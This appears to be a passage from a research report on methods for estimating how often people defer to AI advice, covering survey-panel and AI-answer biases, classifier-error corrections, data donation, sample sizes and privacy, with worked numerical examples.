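Panels also differ. EMI, a market research firm that sells samples from several panels, found that 44% of people in one panel used AI to make images, 17 percentage points more than in the panel with the lowest figure. EMI has a commercial interest in showing that panels differ, but its result gives some idea of how much a figure could change just by switching panel suppliers.

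Online volunteers are more likely than other people to use AI, so studies that rely on them probably make deference look more common than it is. Their experience with AI may also make them better at spotting its mistakes, which would partly offset this bias.

### Answers written with AI

Some people now use AI to answer surveys. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants from one online platform said they had used it for help with questions that require a written answer. Many did so because the instructions seemed unclear, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

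In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) gave 250 US participants a survey about drones and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between tabs to look for signs of AI use. The share who appeared to have used AI for at least one written answer ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website where people do small tasks for pay. On Prolific, they found no AI use in the group they had asked to avoid it. They could not confirm which answers came from AI, and each group had only about 50 people.

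A larger study found much less, but it looked for surveys that a chatbot had completed by itself. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were so poor that they probably came from older, simpler bots.

Prolific paid for this study and made the detection tool, which outside researchers can't test. Both objections come from Sean Westwood, a political scientist who showed in 2025 that chatbots could complete online surveys undetected. In the company's own test, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. But with so few human surveys in the test, the tool could still wrongly flag as many as about 2 or 3% of human responses, enough to account for all the flagged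 responses from the 12 companies.

AI-written answers matter most when a survey measures something rare. Suppose 5% of real respondents have deferred to AI in the past month, and a chatbot fills in 8% of the questionnaires. The survey result will be 4.6% if the chatbot always answers "no" and 12.6% if it always answers "yes".

Nobody knows whether chatbots answering surveys for people would report more or less deference than those people would. The evidence that respondents get help from AI concerns written answers, but most of the survey figures in earlier sections come from multiple-choice questions. Removing responses suspected of coming from a chatbot could create a different bias, because someone who lets a chatbot state his opinions may be the kind of person the survey is meant to count.

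### Figures that go out of date

The main chat data come from December 2025, and the public sample in the aircraft experiment comes from 2022. Several experiments used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. By September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the weekly users of ChatGPT alone at 1.2 billion. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but more users probably means more cases of deference, even if each user defers no more often.

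Models have also improved, which affects how often people defer and how often they are right to. In the earlier example, a person answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI makes errors independent of hers. As the AI becomes more accurate, she has more reason to side with it when they disagree. In the table, her assumed rate of siding with the AI rises from 40% to 60% to 80% of disagreements, and she cannot tell in which ones the AI is wrong.

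| AI's accuracy | Disagreements per 100 questions | AI is right in | She sides with the AI in | AI is wrong when she sides with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38 | 24 | 15 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 34 | 27 | 20 | 4.2 |
| 98% | 31 | 29 | 25 | 1.1 |

If a person defers to AI more often than before but gives in to a wrong answer only about a fifth as often, a study that counted only harmful cases would report a large improvement, while one that counted every case would report a large increase in deference.

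The result depends on her becoming more willing to defer. If she sided with the AI in 60% of disagreements throughout, she would defer less often as it improved (23, 20 and then 18 times per 100 questions), because a more accurate AI would disagree with her less. People's willingness to defer may also grow more slowly than AI improves. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that early experiences with a system strongly shape later behaviour, so someone who caught a chatbot inventing facts in 2023 may still distrust a much better one.

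People's own accuracy can change as well. In one clinical study that Bengio and colleagues describe, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after they began working with it. If their skills keep declining, the AI will be right in a larger share of disagreements, so deferring will be more reasonable in each case. But the doctors will also be less able to catch the AI's remaining mistakes.

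The table below shows how each gap probably affects the picture.

| Gap | Evidence | How deference probably looks as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Children and teenagers | 12% of US children would ask a chatbot first about health; 42% think AI can tell true from false | Slightly rarer |
| Older and offline adults | 27% had never used AI in a phone survey, 2.4% in an online one | Commoner |
| Africa, Asia and Latin America | Use is probably below 10% in many countries, but some users there may be very trusting | Commoner for the world's population; can't tell for users |
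| Users of other chatbots | 59% of US teenagers had used ChatGPT, 3% Claude | Can't tell |
| AI summaries in search | People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits | Rarer |
| Built-in AI and agents | 46% of US workers used AI by mid-2025; no data on choices that agents hide | Rarer |
| Professionals and institutions | Automation bias in diagnosis; court sanctions over unverified citations | Rarer for people affected; can't tell for people who defer |
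| Volunteers in online panels | Use of AI for images differed by 17 points between panels | Commoner |
| AI-written survey answers | From under 10% to over 80% of participants, depending on the platform | Can't tell |
| Age of the figures | More users and more accurate models since December 2025 | Rarer for the number of cases; can't tell for the share of users |

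## How could a share of the population be estimated?

A study designed to estimate this share could fill many of these gaps. Researchers would still have to convert what they can count, such as conversations that a language model flags, into a share of people. Small mistakes in that conversion can make the estimate many times too high or too low.

### From conversations to people

Suppose one chatbot conversation in 1,000 contains an episode of authority displacement, and every user has 100 conversations (both numbers are invented). If everyone runs the same risk, the chance that a user has no episode is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 0.905, so about 9.5% of users have at least one.

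In reality, people differ in how much they use chatbots and how readily they defer. If someone has n conversations in a period, and the chance of an episode in each is p, their chance of at least one episode is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The share of people with an episode is the average of this figure over everyone, including non-users, whose n is 0. The formula assumes that an episode in one conversation doesn't make another more or less likely.

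The result depends heavily on how the episodes are spread across users. In every row below, each user has 100 conversations and the overall rate is one episode per 1,000 conversations.

| Who has the episodes | Chance in each of their conversations | Share of users with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10% of users | 1% | 6.3% |
| 1% of users | 10% | 1.0% |
| 0.2% of users | 50% | 0.2% |

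If a company published only the rate per conversation, nobody could tell which row applied, and the top figure is nearly 50 times the bottom one.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured a different behaviour, both as a share of submissions and as a share of people. They looked at how often participants in Prolific studies got help with their answers from ChatGPT. The 408 participants, all weekly ChatGPT users, made about 1,750 submissions each, and 1% of the 712,930 total involved such help. Only 68% of the participants got help at least once, whereas practically all of them would have if the help had been spread evenly. Only 13.5% got help with at least 2% of their submissions, and 21 people accounted for 64% of the submissions with help.

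A random conversation is also more likely to come from a heavy user. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026; not the OpenAI paper of the same name) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Users averaged 162 conversations each, but half had 60 or fewer and a quarter had 15 or fewer, so the less active half produced at most 12% of the conversations.

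Heavy users contribute more conversations to a random sample of conversations than other users do. If they have learned to distrust chatbots, deference will look rarer than it is for the typical user, and if they use chatbots heavily because they trust them, it will look more common. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing people at random and then examining each person's conversations. If they have only a sample of conversations, they can give less weight to those from heavy users, so that a conversation from someone with 200 counts a twentieth as much as one from someone with 10.

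The number of conversations also depends on the period. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat histories of 300 people, who averaged 461 conversations over 714 days, or roughly 20 a month. This is probably high for the general public, since the study accepted only people with at least 100 conversations. If every conversation had the same one in 1,000 risk of an episode, about 2% of people with 20 conversations a month would have an episode each month.

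A pollster could ask people how much they use chatbots. Epoch AI's *Polling the Public on AI Usage* includes a question on how many messages respondents sent in the past seven days. But one conversation can include many messages, and people report their phone use inaccurately, so chat histories would be more reliable.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

A classifier, such as a language model that flags possible episodes, makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some real episodes and flags some conversations that don't contain one. Its sensitivity is the share of real episodes it flags, and its specificity is the share of other conversations it correctly leaves alone. The rate it reports is therefore:

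observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to ratings by language models:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% flags 0.1% of conversations (again, invented numbers). The answer depends almost entirely on its specificity.

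| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.125% |
| 99.95% | 0.063% |
| 99.9% | 0% |
| 99.8% | −0.125%, which is impossible |

In 100,000 conversations, this classifier flags 100. With a specificity of 99.95%, about 50 of those are false alarms. The other 50 are four-fifths of the real episodes, so there are about 63 real episodes in all. With a specificity of 99.9%, false alarms alone would account for all 100 flags.

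Checking a classifier well enough takes a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than one conversation in 2,000, people would have to confirm that about 6,000 conversations contain no episode, and the classifier would have to flag none of them. The human check of the Claude ratings covered 50 conversations.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. The model correctly classified 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%. Whenever it rated fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the study set the corrected rate to zero. A check this small works for common events, but would be useless for something that happens in one conversation in 1,000.

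Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the faults in systems that handle transactions for customers. If such a judge reported faults in 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. The judge in the paper flagged nothing in one set of cases, so no correction can recover the true rate for that set.

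A classifier that looks for users who openly call the AI an authority would probably miss most authority displacement. If it caught only 5% of episodes (its sensitivity) and had no false positives, an observed rate of 0.1% would mean a true rate of 2%. If its specificity were 99.95% instead of 100%, the estimated true rate would fall to about 1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that this correction for classifier error becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1.

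False alarms also accumulate over a person's conversations. With a specificity of 99.95%, about 5% of people who never deferred would have at least one flag in 100 conversations. If 2% of people did defer, most of the people flagged could be false cases. Some of the 68% in Sehgal and colleagues' study may also be false cases, because a single flagged submission was enough to count someone. The classifier agreed with a human rater on 88% of the 100 submissions they both rated, all of which overlapped with ChatGPT use.

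### A study that combines several methods

No single method can show what someone thought before, what the AI's advice was, what the person did and why. A better study would combine five:

1. **A random sample of adults**, including people who don't use AI.
2. **Questions about recent decisions**, asked of everyone.
3. **Chat histories** from the users who agree to share them.
4. **A short task** in which some of the AI's advice is wrong.
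5. **A follow-up** a few weeks later to find out what people did.

Researchers have used all of these methods before, but no study found so far combines them to measure authority displacement.

The sample should be random because matching a few characteristics of the population isn't enough. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a sample of 1,510 Americans recruited on Prolific to match the adult population on gender, race and age, but 59% had a four-year degree, compared with 34% of US adults. Pollsters already run suitable surveys of the general public. For example, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults, mainly online but with some interviews by phone.

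Respondents could first list a few decisions they expected to make that month and say which way they were leaning. A month later, the researchers would ask what they had decided, and whether an AI or another person had advised against their original choice. Writing down a view can make people stick to it, so the researchers should ask only a random half of respondents to write theirs down, and compare the two halves.

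Researchers could check these answers against chat histories. In a separate survey by Sehgal and colleagues, only 11% of Prolific workers said they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and a list experiment gave 14%, which wasn't reliably different. About 63% used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it for this purpose, as the donated histories suggest, the true figure would be at least 43% of all workers. The size of this gap is approximate, because the people who shared their histories may have completed more studies and some chats were probably flagged by mistake. Some workers may also have forgotten that they used AI, or been unwilling to tell the platform that pays them.

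A chat history doesn't show whether the user deferred. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which people followed at least one suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the study period. Their definition of following a suggestion included answering ChatGPT's questions and accepting its offers to do more, so it would count someone who accepted an offer to turn a list into a table, even though that person hadn't given up any judgment.

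The follow-up could therefore include a few conversations from the person's own history. An interviewer might say: "On the 12th, you asked whether to take the job in Leeds. What did you think before you asked, and what did you do?" The researchers should choose some conversations at random as well as those the classifier flagged, or they would miss silent deference.

The task would show how people in a random sample respond when AI is wrong. Each person might answer eight everyday questions with AI advice, and the advice would be wrong on two of them. Two questions are too few to tell whether a particular person is prone to defer, but researchers could still compare groups, such as people who say they always check AI's answers and people who say they don't.

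### Who shares their chat history?

In data donation, people download their own records from a company and give researchers a copy. For example, the participants in Karnam and colleagues' study obtained their histories using the right of access in the EU's data protection law.

Many people agree to donate their data but don't go through with it. *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data* describes a study of more than 900 German Facebook users. About 80% were willing to donate, but only about a third of those succeeded. *What do people do online* reports that in other studies, 52% to 79% were willing and 12% to 37% actually donated. When researchers ask at the end of a survey, usually no more than 25% of respondents donate, according to Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues (2025) in *Can't get enough data*.

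Figures for chatbot histories are scarcer. Of the 2,884 people eligible for the study from which Sehgal and colleagues later recruited, 767 (27%) completed it and donated their ChatGPT history. They were all established weekly users who regularly took part in paid studies, so the rate would probably be lower in the general population.

The German part of an international social survey came closest to the sampling proposed here. Everyone selected for it also received a flyer inviting them to donate Google searches or Spotify data. *„Search and Stream“ Supplementary Data Donation Survey linking to the ISSP 2024* contains answers from just 81 participants. A flyer is easy to ignore, so an interviewer who helped people download their files would probably recruit more participants.

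People who donate can also differ from those who don't:

- In a German study of Google searches, younger people were more likely to agree and to complete the donation, as were Green Party voters (*Opting in but not Donating*).
- *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compares 237 people who donated conversations with Character.AI's chatbots with those who didn't. Donors had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves and were more often single, but they had lower well-being and used the chatbots less intensively.
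- Only four of the 300 people in Karnam and colleagues' study were 65 or older, although this also reflects who uses Prolific and ChatGPT.

The bias can be small. Of the 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories, 425 later shared their Prolific records too, and their ChatGPT use was almost identical to that of the other 342. But all 767 had already agreed to donate once, so this comparison doesn't show how they differed from people who would never donate.

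A history from one chatbot also isn't a complete record of someone's AI use. About 76% of the workers in the study by Sehgal and colleagues used another AI service more than once a month. Researchers would have to request histories from every chatbot a person uses, and would still miss AI summaries in search results.

### Weighting for who agrees

If some groups donate more readily than others, researchers can give more weight to donors from the less willing groups. Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 heavy and 1,000 light chatbot users, with the invented results below.

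| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| In the survey | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Donate their history | 400 | 100 |
| Donors who deferred that month | 24 | 1 |
| People each donor represents | 2.5 | 10 |
| Estimated number who deferred | 60 | 10 |

Of the 500 donors, 25 deferred, or 5%. After weighting, the estimate is 70 out of 2,000, or 3.5%.

Weighting works only if donors resemble non-donors within each group. If people who let a chatbot make their relationship decisions are too embarrassed to share their chat history, the estimate will be too low even after weighting. Researchers could partly check for this by comparing donors' and non-donors' survey answers about recent decisions. *The Rise of AI Companions* uses a Heckman selection model, a statistical method that estimates the chance of donating together with the outcome. This method can account for some hidden differences, but only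 under assumptions that are hard to test.

### Finding rare cases in two phases

If only a few people defer, most careful reading and interviewing will find no cases. Two-phase sampling reduces this wasted effort. In the first phase, researchers use a quick screen, such as a classifier and a short questionnaire, to sort everyone into likely and unlikely cases. In the second, they investigate most of the likely cases and a random sample of the unlikely ones.

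Suppose there are 1,200 donors. The first phase marks 150 as likely cases, and interviews confirm 30 of them. The researchers also interview 210 of the other 1,050, one in five, and find two cases. Each of those stands for five people, so the estimated total is:

30 + (2 × 5) = 40, or 3.3% of 1,200

The unlikely cases add most of the uncertainty. If the researchers had happened to find one in this group instead of two, the estimate would be 2.9%, and with four it would be 4.2%. If they skipped the group, they couldn't tell how many people the first phase missed.

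*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses part of this approach to find pregnancies mentioned in police reports of car crashes. Only about one report in 1,000 is a true case, so the paper corrects for classifier error only within the reports picked out by an initial search, where true cases were much more common. The correction uses a check of 174 reports, weighted to represent the rest of that group.

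### How many people would it take?

To estimate a share near 2% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, a simple random sample would need:

1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 3,000 people

About 60 of them would be cases, which is too few for reliable comparisons between, say, five age groups.

Weighting increases the number of people needed because some people's answers then count for more than others'. Pew Research Center's survey of 5,119 people had a margin of error of 1.6 points, compared with about 1.4 for a simple random sample of that size. If this study lost as much precision, it would need about 4,200 people.

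Relying on chat histories would require surveying far more adults. If 73% of adults have used AI, as Quinnipiac's phone survey found, 3,000 adults would include about 2,200 users. If only a quarter of users donated their histories, the researchers would have to survey 12,000 adults to get 2,200 histories, or about 17,000 with the same allowance for weighting.

A cheaper study could ask everyone the survey questions and use the donors to measure how accurate the answers are. Suppose 5% of adults report a case. Among donors, the histories and interviews show that the questions detect 60% of real cases and wrongly count 3% of everyone else. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives:

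(0.05 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.035, or 3.5%

This assumes that donors and non-donors report their behaviour equally accurately. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the error rates. If the questions wrongly counted 4% of non-cases instead of 3%, it would fall to 1.8%. The researchers would therefore need enough donors to measure those rates well, and to report a wider margin of error around the final figure.

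### Privacy, cost and wrong advice

Chat histories are unusually private. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 35% of conversations, and details about family or friends in 12.8% of exchanges. These people haven't agreed to take part. Removing names may not be enough to protect someone's identity, because a job, a town and an illness can together identify them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines what someone could still infer from the anonymised histories of 1,057 people.

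In *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a study of young people's social media messages, the researchers replaced the names of participants' contacts with numbered labels and never read the messages. A study of deference would need people to read some of the donated text to check some of the classifier's decisions, but they could read only short extracts, with the donor's permission for each.

Participants in *The Rise of AI Companions* could remove sensitive passages before sending their data. That protects them, but the passages they remove may be the ones in which they deferred. Researchers could ask donors how many passages they removed and on what subjects. Researchers should also set a date for deleting the data, as Karnam and colleagues did.

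Recruiting thousands of people at random, helping them download files and interviewing them again would probably cost much more than paying donors or checking conversations. Karnam and colleagues paid up to $12 a person, so 2,200 donors would cost up to about $26,000 at the same rates, although a random sample of the public might expect more. Checking 6,000 conversations at five minutes each would take 500 hours.

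People may remember wrong advice after the study, so the researchers should avoid health, money and law, warn people beforehand that the AI can be wrong, and correct every error as soon as the task ends. The warning may make people more careful than they are at home, so the results could understate deference. Learning that they followed wrong advice might also change how people use chatbots afterwards, so the task should come after the follow-up on real decisions.

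For some questions, the researchers could test the AI's influence without misleading anyone. For example, they could ask people to choose between two equally good holiday plans and have the AI recommend one at random. If people chose the recommended plan more often than the other, the AI's advice must have influenced them. The result wouldn't show whether they deferred to the AI or found its reasons convincing, unless the researchers also varied the reasons.

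### Reporting a range

Even a large study would leave some cases unclear. A woman may not remember what she thought before she asked a chatbot about her job, or whether she considered its reasons. A single percentage would hide how the researchers classified people like her, so they should publish results under more than one rule. With 3,000 people in a simple random sample, the results might look like this (invented numbers):

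| Who counts as a case | People | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: clearly meets all three conditions of the working definition, on a serious matter | 60 | 2% | 1.5% to 2.5% |
| Also includes clear cases on trivial matters | 120 | 4% | 3.3% to 4.7% |
| Loose: also includes people whose earlier view or reasons are unclear | 240 | 8% | 7% to 9% |

The researchers could report that between 2% and 8% of adults deferred to AI that month, depending on the definition. Averaging the strict and loose results to get 5% would look more precise but wouldn't match either definition. A larger sample would narrow the interval around each estimate but wouldn't close the gap between 2% and 8%. To close that gap, the researchers would need better evidence of what people thought before they asked the AI, and agreement on which decisions matter.
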